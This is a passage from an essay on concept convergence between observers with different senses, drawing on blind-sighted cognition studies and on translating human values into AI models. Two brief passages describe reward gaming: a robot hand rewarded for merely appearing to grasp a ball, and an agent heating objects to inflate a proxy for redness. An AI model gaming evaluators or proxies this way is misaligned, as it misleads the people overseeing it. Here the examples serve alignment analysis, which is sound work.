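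In the main task, each participant sorted 30 animals into piles three times: by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put them in the same pile. This gave a table of similarities for each group, and the researchers correlated the tables.

| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individual with sighted group | Blind individual with sighted group | Blind individual with blind group |
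|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The first column compares group averages, which smooth out differences between people. The second shows how well sighted people agree among themselves, so it serves as a ceiling for the third. The gap between 0.60 and 0.46 for shape could be due to chance in samples of this size, but the gaps for texture and colour are too large for that. No blind participant sorted colours as the sighted group did. Blind participants also hardly agreed with one another about colour, so they didn't share a different scheme.

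Blind and sighted participants both separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land mammals. They differed mostly within these categories. When sorting by texture, only sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate group. When ordering animals by size, both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently placed bears above cows. Like vision and language models, blind and sighted people thus share more coarse structure than fine structure.

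*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a similar result from a preregistered study. Blind and sighted participants expressed words through silent gestures and listed the features of things. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge but differed in details related to their own experience of sensing and handling things, most of all for animals.

Where the two groups differ, the blind group is sometimes more accurate. When asked what covers a shark, 55% of blind participants chose scales, while 75% of sighted participants chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily, so inferring the answer from the fact that sharks are fish could work better than relying on how sharks look.

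### Colours and the reasons for them

Colour is a harder test than shape because no other human sense registers it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, separated knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has that colour. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, the study compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people and used 54 objects of three kinds:

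- natural things, such as strawberries;
- artefacts whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs;
- artefacts whose colour has none, such as books.

Half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour of bananas, compared with nearly all sighted participants. But when the researchers asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour, the two groups gave similar answers. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought a match less likely for two books.

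Blind and sighted participants also gave similar explanations. About half of each group said the colours of objects like stop signs come from convention, and a quarter said they make the object easier to see. For natural things, about a third of each group said the colour just is that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (Neuroscience News) gives the example of polar bears. The sighted participants all said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, but quite a few blind participants said they are black to absorb heat. Those blind participants were wrong about the colour, but they gave a sensible explanation of what an animal's colour is for.

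The researchers also invented objects from a remote island, so that nobody could rely on memory. Participants heard, for example, about a spiky green gem the size of a hand and judged whether the next one would also be green. Blind and sighted people again thought a shared colour was more likely for natural objects, and for artefacts whose colour had a purpose, than for other artefacts.

The detailed statistics show one small difference between the groups. Blind participants drew a weaker contrast between natural things and ordinary artefacts than sighted participants did when the objects were real, but not when they were invented. This is probably because sighted people can supplement their general ideas with memories of seeing real bananas and cars, but have no such memories of an invented object like an island gem.

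*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) asked people to estimate how many colours an artefact has. The 60 artefacts came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but not the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with painkillers. The participants were 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people, 40 of whom served as a reference group.

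A typical blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the reference group's average, and a typical sighted participant's at 0.72. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and by the same margin. A stricter test used only the difference within each pair, which removes anything that depends on shape. On this test, the two sighted groups agreed at 0.86, but blind and sighted people agreed at only 0.51. Sighted participants often explained their answers by recalling objects they owned, while blind participants tended to mention the maker's aims, such as catching a child's attention.

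*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many people born blind also know how colours relate to one another, such as that red is closer to orange than to green. For them, colour is a latent variable that they can reason about but not measure.

However, people can know about a distinction without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when they sorted the foods into groups. The sorting results alone would have suggested that they didn't know the colours.

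### Inference or testimony

Blind people learn about colour mainly through language. They can learn from *testimony*, here meaning direct statements such as "polar bears are white", or by *inference* from general knowledge, some of which also comes from language. For example, a person who knows that robins are birds and that birds have feathers can infer that robins have feathers.

The table of cubes and balls shows when each is useful. Suppose an observer with only the touch probe wants to know the colours of 1,000 objects. Colour is independent of everything the probe registers, so someone has to tell the observer the colour of each object, which takes 1,000 statements. But if red objects were warm and blue objects cold 90% of the time, one sentence stating this rule would let the observer guess about 900 colours correctly. The rule would also apply to new objects.

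Animal shape and texture resemble the second case, because related animals tend to have similar bodies and coverings. In the 2019 study by Kim and colleagues, the sighted group's sorting correlated with evolutionary relatedness at 0.45 for shape and 0.48 for texture, but only 0.03 for colour, since distantly related animals such as polar bears, swans and sheep can all be white. The blind group's sorting correlated with relatedness for all three features, at 0.50, 0.56 and 0.21. Blind participants apparently relied to some extent on an animal's kind even for colour, where it is a poor guide.

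If testimony were the main source, blind and sighted people should disagree most about features that are hard to describe. To test this, the researchers asked sighted participants to name their piles and measured how consistently they used the same words. If $n_i$ is the number of times people used word $i$ and $N$ is the total number of words, the measure is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

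This is the chance that two words drawn at random are the same. If seven of ten people said "grey" and three said "brown", the chance would be 48/90, or about 0.53. The actual averages were 0.11 for shape, 0.17 for texture and 0.47 for colour. Colour was by far the easiest feature to put into words, but the groups also disagreed about it most.

This argument has a gap, because people may rarely mention things that are easy to say. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility and knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) then analysed a large body of text and argued in a letter that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. If they are right, the disagreement about colour shows that testimony is scarce, but not that blind people make little use of it when they get it. Most blind people do know that school buses are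 yellow, and Hauptman and colleagues point out that they could learn this only by being told.

Mistakes are better evidence of inference. Between 30% and 50% of blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur. Probably no one had told them this, but most land mammals do have fur. In another task, participants chose which of three animals differed most in shape. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

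A learner could make the same mistakes without reasoning about kinds. *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, 2019) proposed that people might pick up visual knowledge from which words tend to occur together. "Elephant" occurs in many of the same contexts as the names of furry mammals, so someone who only tracked such patterns might wrongly conclude that elephants have fur. In their reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) argued that programs that learn from text would also do better if they made inferences, explicitly or implicitly, from one feature to another and from one animal to others of its kind. That narrows the disagreement, since a statistical learner that generalizes from lions to bears is doing something close to inference.

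The later studies make a purely statistical account harder to defend, though they don't rule it out. The island objects were new, so participants had never heard anyone mention their colours. But they did hear ordinary words such as "gem" and "gadget", and could have learned associations between those words and colour. Participants' explanations are harder to attribute to such associations, particularly in the case of the black polar bear, which goes against what people usually say about polar bears.

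### The same brain areas

Some brain regions respond more to one category of things than to others. The best known is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, which responds much more to faces than to houses, bodies or other objects. If such a region developed in people who had never seen a face, its specialization could not depend on sight.

Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults who were born blind to recognize faces with a device that turns images into sound. In brain scans, the fusiform gyrus, the fold that contains the face area, responded more strongly to these faces than to other categories presented through the same device. Its activity also depended on whether a face was upright. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports a related result.

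Experiments on monkeys seem to point the other way. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques that saw hands and bodies but no faces during their first year because their keepers wore masks. The monkeys developed regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places but none for faces. Later exposure to faces never produced face regions as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

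The two findings are compatible if a face region needs some experience of faces but can get it through senses other than sight. The blind adults received information about faces as sound, and they may also have touched faces before the training. This explanation is tentative because it compares sighted monkeys with blind people. The device also gives its user part of what a camera records, so the study is more like the case of people who use thermal cameras to detect infrared than a test of what someone learns without any visual information.

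Even clear evidence that blind and sighted people use the same brain region for a category would be weak evidence that they share the same concepts. A region's location may depend on its connections to the rest of the brain, which people inherit whether or not they can see. Two people could use the same patch of cortex for animals and still group the animals differently. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind participants had the usual specialization for living things in networks that process meaning, but differed from sighted people in how similar they judged two birds or two mammals to be, such as a crow and a dove. The two groups differed less when they compared places, such as a swamp and a bay.

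A closer test would compare the patterns of activity inside a region. If crows and doves produced similar patterns in sighted people but not in blind people, the region's fine structure would differ between the two groups. The similarity judgments suggest that such differences exist, at least for birds.

### Observers with no senses at all

A language model that has learned only from text lacks every human sense, including the touch and hearing that blind people have, but it has access to far more testimony than any person could hear or read. Hauptman and colleagues cite tests by Marjieh and colleagues (2024) in which language models predicted human sensory judgments in six modalities. Hauptman's group also gave its own task about numbers of colours to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

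GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, as people did. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual participants, whether blind or sighted. For the differences within pairs, its correlation was 0.60 with blind people but only 0.23 with sighted people. The researchers infer that people and the model learn from language in different ways. With just 30 pairs, though, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5, so it is too early to say that the model resembles blind people more than sighted people.

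On particular colour facts, GPT-4 seems closer to sighted people than blind people are. Hauptman and colleagues report that it gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. A large enough body of text therefore contains the facts that many blind participants lacked, which suggests that blind people miss them because they are rarely stated. Text can also mislead. Hauptman and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues in which some smaller language models gave green as the colour of bananas, apparently because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

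GPT-4 may have been trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues say their version was trained only on text, but *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, which found that GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with human ones, treats GPT-4 as a model of both language and vision. Even a version that accepts only text could have learned from images. A fair comparison with blind people would need a model whose training data are public and contain no images.

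Much of that text also comes from sighted people. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its answer began "Most I've seen". It had learned both what sighted people say about manuals and how they justify it.

Other researchers compare language models with human brains directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure. In 22 of the studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's vectors to brain activity and measured how well it predicted new activity. Such a map can predict well even when the two systems organize information quite differently. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrank or reversed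 when they controlled for the larger models' longer vectors.

### Distinctions that travel through language

Shared language can make two observers agree even when nothing else would. On the original table, the camera and the touch probe have only shape in common, which is 1 bit. If the observer with the camera says "red" or "blue" whenever the other observer touches an object, the second observer can identify shape, warmth and colour. The two then have shape and colour in common, which is 2 bits, although the world, the sensors and the observers' ability to learn are unchanged.

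Words transmit arbitrary groupings, such as the earlier division of the objects into "toys" and "parts", just as easily. People seem to pass on associations through words too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Red things are not generally heavier than yellow ones, so the shared judgment more likely comes from how people talk about colours than from any regularity in the world.

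Agreement between blind and sighted people is therefore compatible with all three positions on convergence. Wentworth could say that capable observers make up for a missing sense, in this case by asking someone who has it. Kulveit could attribute the agreement to a shared language, and *Abstractions are not Natural* could attribute it to how similar the two groups are otherwise.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Talking tends to bring people's concepts together, so a difference that persists through decades of conversation is evidence that the missing sense matters. One such difference is in the finer groupings of land mammals. This evidence is limited because blind participants also rated the animals as less familiar (2.6 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.3 for sighted participants), and they may have had less reason to learn about them. Kim and colleagues suggest that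 the groups might agree more about things that matter in daily life. They mention Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Landau and Gleitman studied in the 1980s, who knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

The studies also test agreement mostly in one direction. Researchers measure how well blind people reproduce distinctions that sighted people make, often scoring their answers against a sighted group's. According to Kim and colleagues, blind people are better than sighted people at recognizing voices and Braille-like patterns, so they may make fine distinctions that sighted people don't. A fuller comparison would also test how well sighted people can sort voices or textures the way blind people do.

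Studies of people who share a language cannot show what those people would have learned without it, and raising children in isolation to find out would be unethical. Researchers could instead train two artificial learners with different sensors in the same world, first separately and then with a channel for exchanging messages, and measure which distinctions they share at each stage. Any distinctions they shared before the channel opened could not have come from communication.

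## Which value distinctions survive a change of observer

When an agent with unfamiliar sensors is to pursue a human goal, somebody has to restate the goal in terms of that agent's model. If observers converge on the same abstractions, it seems to matter little which agent it is. The inference has three steps:

1. Observers who learn enough about the same world arrive at the same abstractions, whatever their instruments.
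2. A translation into an observer's model can keep a value distinction only if the observer's abstractions draw it.
3. Translations into different observers' models can therefore keep the same value distinctions, so the choice of observer matters little.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Even if that step were entirely true, it would show only that the translations agree with one another, and they could all leave out the same thing.

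### Matching the states of two models

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a method for translating a utility function between two models, each with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor signal. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ holds the probability of each signal in each state.

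Let $U_0$ be the utility function on the old model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state $j$ is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i).$$

A second map, $\psi$, goes from the old model to the new one. Good maps let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the same answer as the new model gives directly. The translated state should also produce the same signals. A computer searches for the two maps that minimize the total mismatch in both directions:

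$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, the new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to the old second and third positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new second position would have had a utility of 1 and the new middle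 position about 0.5.

The method depends on the signals staying the same. Suppose an agent observes the table of cubes and balls, and an engineer replaces its camera with a touch probe. The two matrices $A$ now describe different signals, so they can't be compared, and only the transitions are left to match. Because nothing on the table ever changes, all 24 one-to-one matchings between the camera's four groups and the probe's four groups fit perfectly. One of them would turn a preference for red cubes into a preference for cold balls.

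Records of both instruments examining the same objects would solve this problem. They would show, for instance, that a warm cube is equally likely to be red or blue, and $\phi$ could use those probabilities. Convergence could also help if both models contained concepts similar enough to match without such records.

### Values about things nobody observes

De Blanc starts from a utility function that a programmer has written down, and nobody has written one down for human values. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to say what such a function would be about. People care about latent variables in their own models, such as whether a stranger is happy, and they care about the actual values of those variables, not their estimates of them. An AI system that only convinced them the stranger was happy would not give them what they want.

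Some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's model will make poor predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts. De Blanc's method would still return an answer, whether or not it makes sense, because $\phi$ gives every new state a distribution over the old ones. Neither model determines whether a person who stops believing in ghosts would begin to care about the memory of the dead instead or drop the concern.

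Wentworth thinks many other latent variables do refer to something. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees are a recurring pattern and that examining one tree helps predict others. If a human concept improves predictions, other observers have a reason to learn it too.

Behaviour reveals only some of a person's values, however. Wentworth points out that a person's choices can't show how much they care about people whose lives those choices never affect. Similarly, someone who has only a camera may value warmth but can't tell warm objects from cold ones, so their choices will show no preference for warm ones. A system that inferred their values from those choices would give warmth no weight, so the distinction would be lost before any translation began.

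### How much of a utility function each observer keeps

The table makes it possible to calculate what a translation loses. Score each feature 1 or 0, with 1 for a cube, for red, for warm and for an original, and let the utility of an object be the sum of its scores:

$$U = S + C + W + O.$$

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a more general version of this form. It assumes that a person judges an outcome by adding up the strengths of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person likes that feature. On the table, every weight is 1.

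An observer with only the camera has to give all red cubes the same utility. The four kinds of red cube have utilities of 4, 3, 3 and 2, so a sensible replacement is their average, 3. This is the expected utility of a red cube when the observer knows nothing else about it, and it has a smaller average squared error than any other single number.

If $G$ is the group an object belongs to, the variance of utility splits into a part that the averages keep and a part that they lose:

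$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[U \mid G]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(U \mid G)\big].$$

The features are independent and each has a variance of 1/4, so the total variance is 1 and each feature contributes a quarter of it.

| Features the translation keeps | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|
| Shape alone, which both observers detect | 25% |
| Shape and colour (camera) | 50% |
| Shape and warmth (probe) | 50% |
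| Shape, colour and warmth (both instruments together) | 75% |

The last 25% is due to originality, which neither instrument registers, so pooling their readings doesn't recover it.

The camera and the probe have equal scores, but the camera's translation is $S + C + 1$ and the probe's is $S + W + 1$. The correlation between the two translations is only 0.5. Offered a cold red cube and a warm blue one, an agent with the camera's translation takes the red cube, while an agent with the probe's takes the blue one.

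The weights matter too. For independent features with even odds, each feature's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its weight. If shape has a weight of 3 and the other features keep a weight of 1, shape accounts for 75% of the variance and either observer keeps 83%, so it hardly matters which one the translator chooses. If colour has the weight of 3 instead, the camera keeps 83% and the probe 17%. Only the utility function differs between the two cases. The observers are equally convergent in both, and no measure of similarity between them takes the utility function into account.

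### Recovering a missing feature from a correlated one

An observer can estimate a feature it doesn't detect if that feature is correlated with one it does. Suppose again that colour and warmth agree 90% of the time. A warm object is red with probability 0.9, and a cold one with probability 0.1. The probe's estimate of redness is always 0.4 above or below the average of 0.5, so its variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Colour has a variance of 0.25. Warmth therefore recovers 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the variance due to colour.

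If the two features agree with probability $p$, the share is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 25% for 75% agreement and 96% for 99% agreement. Adding a second clue that is as reliable as warmth and has independent errors would raise the share from 64% to 78%. This fits Wentworth's expectation that capable observers can make up for a missing sense, since they can find and combine more clues.

The correlation also brings the two translations of the full utility function closer together, so the choice of observer matters less. The camera and the probe now each keep 76% of the function's variance, compared with 82% for both together, and the correlation between their translations rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

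But the agent's own actions can break the correlation. Suppose a person cares only about redness and the agent has only the probe. The translation gives warm objects a utility of 0.9 and cold objects 0.1. If the agent picks warm objects as it finds them, 90% of its choices will be red. If it has a heater, it can raise the utility of any cold object from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing the object's colour. The 64% figure applies to objects that nobody has altered, and an agent with a goal has a reason to alter them.

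### Four kinds of value distinction

These cases suggest a way to sort value distinctions by what happens to them when the observer changes.

| Kind of distinction | Example | What survives | Does convergence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Cube or ball | All of it, with either observer | Yes |
| Private to one instrument | Red or blue, when colour is independent of warmth | All of it with the camera, none with the probe | No |
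| Recoverable by correlation | Red or blue, when colour and warmth agree 90% of the time | All of it with the camera, 64% with the probe | Yes, while the correlation lasts |
| Invisible to all | Original or copy | None of it | No |

Both observers can draw a shared distinction, and convergence is a reason to expect that they will. For a recoverable distinction, it is a reason to expect that the observer without the sensor will learn the correlation and use it. Learning can't help with a private distinction, so someone has to choose the observer with the right instrument, add a sensor, or let one observer inform the other.

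For an invisible distinction, the conclusion that the choice of observer doesn't matter is true, but only because every observer loses the distinction.

A distinction can move from one kind to another when the available instruments or the regularities in the world change. For example, if each sale of an original left a written record, an observer that could read the records could tell originals from copies. People born blind can partly infer the colours of many objects from language and general knowledge.

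### Rare distinctions with high stakes

Classifying a distinction correctly requires knowing whether each observer draws it. The usual evidence is a similarity score, but these scores mostly reflect broad categories, and a utility function may depend on fine details.

Suppose one object in a thousand has a hairline crack that will make it explode, and that a crack lowers its utility by 100. Cracks are independent of the other features. Learning whether an object is cracked provides only 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for its shape, because the answer is nearly always no. Yet cracks account for 91% of the variance of utility. Two observers could agree perfectly about shape, colour and warmth, and a translation from one to the other could still lose most of the variance of utility.

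A similarity score can also underestimate how well values translate between observers. The two cameras that give shape and colour opposite weights had no nearest neighbours in common, but both can express any utility function that depends on shape and colour. For translation, checking whether the new observer can recover each value distinction is more useful than measuring how similarly the two observers arrange objects.

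### Agreement between observers who share a blind spot

Agreement among observers also doesn't reveal what they all miss. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which human evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball and judged its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. More evaluators watching the same video would probably have agreed with them. A second camera, to the side of the hand, would have revealed the mistake.

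Lang and Forré instead propose modeling what the evaluator believes. A system that models the evaluator as believing the hand was holding the ball can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator likes grasping, rather than a hand in front of a ball. This recovers the correct value from mistaken feedback. But someone must know what the evaluator believed, and the system needs some way to tell a real grasp from an apparent one. If the system learns only from the same video, it may be unable to make that distinction either.

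### Having a concept without valuing it

Two agents can share every concept and still want opposite things. The utility functions $U = S$ and $U = 1 - S$ make the same value distinction, between cubes and balls, but one is higher for cubes and the other for balls. A translation therefore has to carry over both the concepts and the weights, and attach each weight to the right concept.

The second task may be harder. A capable system that learns about people will probably have a concept for a stranger's happiness and another for whether the stranger looks happy to someone who sees a photograph. Both concepts help with prediction, so a convergence argument is a reason to expect both, but not to expect that training will direct the system's goal at the first. If photographs of smiling people nearly always show happy people, that person's ratings will fit both concepts about equally well. Kulveit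 has the same worry about moral concepts, where two versions of goodness might differ only once a powerful system optimizes for one of them.

Shared concepts are still necessary for value alignment. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what a person can value depends on the concepts they use. They analyse inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and show that a system that neglects the person's concepts can make systematic errors about their values.

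Suppose a person picks out red objects from the table while an observer with only the touch probe keeps track. If colour and warmth agree 90% of the time, 90% of the person's choices are warm, and the observer may conclude that the person likes warmth and bring them warm blue objects. Rane and colleagues propose that a system should infer the person's concepts and values together, and in their experiments people reasoned about an agent's concepts in a similar way. An observer that considered that the person might be using a feature it couldn't sense would at least have an explanation for the 10% of choices that were cold.

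*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. This is evidence that similar representations make values easier to teach, but the agents still had to learn those values from feedback.

### Which disagreements a task can tolerate

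Observers may not need to agree about everything to work together. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) asks which disagreements two agents must resolve for a given joint task. His example is an object moving at a constant speed towards the place where the agents will hand it over.

Agent A estimates the remaining distance and the speed, while agent B directly estimates the time left. The agents can compare their estimates by converting both to a predicted hand-off time. Suppose that at 1 second, A estimates that the object has 8 metres to go at 2 metres per second, so it predicts $q_A = 1 + 8/2 = 5$ seconds. At 2 seconds, B estimates that 3 seconds remain, so it predicts $q_B = 2 + 3 = 5$ seconds. The agents have access only to the difference between the two predictions, which is zero.

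That difference would also be zero if both predictions were 7 seconds. Whether this matters depends on the task:

- If the agents only have to act at the same moment, the difference contains everything they need, and they can ignore the possibility of a shared error.
- If they have to act when the object arrives, a shared error makes them fail together. If it actually arrives at 7 seconds, both act two seconds early, in perfect agreement.

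In the second task, one further measurement is enough to find both errors. If the object passes a landmark known to be 2 seconds from the hand-off place, A can add 2 seconds to the time of passing and compare the result with its prediction. This gives A's error, and the difference between the two predictions then gives B's. Mastrogiovanni calls such a measurement an *anchor*.

The general condition compares two sets. Let $q = (q_A, q_B)$ be the pair of predictions, $\Omega(q)$ the set of all pairs that the available evidence can't tell apart from $q$, and $[q]$ the set of all pairs that lead to the same result in the task. The agents know enough when

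$$\Omega(q) \subseteq [q].$$

The proof is short. If the condition holds, all pairs compatible with the evidence have the same result, so the evidence determines it. If the condition fails, two pairs with the same evidence have different results, so no rule based on that evidence can distinguish them.

When the quantities vary smoothly, Mastrogiovanni also derives a minimum number of anchors. This minimum is the number of independent ways the predictions can shift slightly that don't change the evidence but do change the result. It is 0 for acting at the same moment and 1 for acting on arrival, although the agents, their sensors and their concepts are the same in both tasks.

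Agents may not even need to know the exact result to succeed. Suppose agents A and B each have to act within 0.3 seconds of the arrival. If a signal confirms that A's prediction is within 0.2 seconds of it, and the agents know their predictions differ by at most 0.1 seconds, then B's prediction must be within 0.3 seconds. Both will succeed, although neither knows its exact error.

### A utility function as the task

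If a utility function defines the task, observers have to resolve only the disagreements that affect utility. On the table, the utility $U = S + C + W + O$ has five possible values, from 0 to 4. An observer needs to know how many of the four features an object has, but not which ones, so the sixteen states merge into five groups.

The camera and the probe together don't meet the condition, because each of their groups contains an original and a copy whose utilities differ by 1. One anchor, a reliable answer to whether the object is an original, would be enough. A less demanding goal may need no anchor. If a person is satisfied with any object whose utility is at least 2, an agent with only the camera can be certain of success by bringing a red cube, because every red cube has a utility of at least 2.

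This approach gives a better criterion than convergence for deciding when the choice of observer matters. Two observers with very different concepts can serve the same goal if their differences never change the utility of what they do. But a single difference that does change utility, such as whether they distinguish cracked objects from intact ones, can prevent this even when their concepts are otherwise nearly identical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the Platonic representation hypothesis, similarly argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a task-based analysis of representation.

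However, a utility function is a harder task than a hand-off. In the hand-off, Mastrogiovanni specifies the correct result from outside, as the physical time of arrival, and assumes that each agent can already convert its own estimate into a predicted time. A human utility function is defined on a person's latent variables, so someone has to translate it into another agent's model before checking whether two situations in that model have the same utility. The condition provides a test for when to stop refining the translation, but no method for starting it.

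Planning also requires more distinctions than evaluation. Suppose a person cares only about colour, and warm blue objects turn red overnight. A warm blue cube and a cold blue cube have the same utility today, but an agent that merges them can't choose the one that will be red tomorrow. A planning agent therefore needs every distinction that affects the utility of what could follow from each available action. Mastrogiovanni considers one task at a time and notes that an agent with many tasks may have to keep finer distinctions. An agent pursuing a broad goal over a long period is in that position, and may need nearly all the distinctions that a good predictor would keep.

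People also may not have utility functions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are too complex and implicit to define mathematically. They come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts, so no single function could combine them. A partial answer is to use a family of utility functions, one for each context or standard, and keep every distinction that matters to any of them. Adding functions can only make the required groups finer. Using a family avoids combining the standards, but it doesn't help with values that nobody can state. Where values are uncertain, a translator has a reason to keep distinctions that seem unimportant, because a later correction can't restore a distinction the model has dropped.

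### Does convergence make alignment easier?

Some researchers hope that convergence will make it easier to align AI systems with human aims. If advanced systems learn human concepts just by modelling the world well, people could read a system's concepts directly, and the system might already contain a usable concept of human values. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that this hope doesn't follow from the evidence. It attributes the agreement among current systems to the human origin of their data. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would not change that, because people also decided what the instruments would measure.

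The essay's other main argument is that physics may not provide a single set of concepts. Newtonian mass is additive and the same for every observer, and no quantity in relativity has all of its properties. The two theories' concepts agree closely at everyday speeds but not elsewhere. Similarly, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in an ideal gas, but it means something quite different for radiation. This is a problem for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, because a definition based on the motion of atoms doesn't cover a region that contains only light. A physicist could extend the concept, but would have to decide what purpose the goal served.

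In a comment on the essay, one reader reported informal results from their own models, which learn from what occurs close together in time. Scrambling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, and the same method worked on both text and gene-expression data. The reader concluded that the essay underrates how much regularities in the world constrain what systems learn. The results concern one learning method applied to different data, so they don't show that learners with different sensors arrive at the same concepts.

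A better reply is that translation doesn't require convergence in the strong sense that the essay attacks. Lang and Forré study when one model can stand in for a person's model even though its features are different. They call the condition *covering*. Roughly, it holds if a linear map turns the model's features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. Write $z$ for the model's features, $h = Mz$ for the person's and $r$ for how much the person likes each one. Then

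$$r^\top h = r^\top M z = (M^\top r)^\top z,$$

so any utility function that is a weighted sum of the person's features is also a weighted sum of the model's. For example, a model might store $S + C$ and $S - C$ instead of shape and colour. Half the sum of these numbers is $S$ and half their difference is $C$, so the model can express any preference about shape and colour without having a separate feature for either. The model may also have any number of additional features that mean nothing to people.

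Lang and Forré prove that a covering model can replace a person's true model for inferring their values if the feedback includes enough combinations of features to leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but this proposal is preliminary. The model must also cover every feature the person cares about, so one that never received information about originality can't cover a person who values originals.

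This reply is fairly strong for systems that learn from human data, because a translator can use a human concept whatever its origin. According to the essay, convergence on human concepts can be useful, but that usefulness depends on how developers train their systems and could end if they change their methods. So the two sides disagree more about what we can assume about later systems than about current ones.

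A system that learned mainly from radar, or from its own experiments, would be a real test. Even if its model arranged familiar objects much as a human's does, that would not show that the model had preserved a human goal. Its designers would have to list the value distinctions they care about, check whether the system can recover each one, and repeat the check in situations the system's own actions create, where a correlation such as the one between warmth and colour is most likely to fail.
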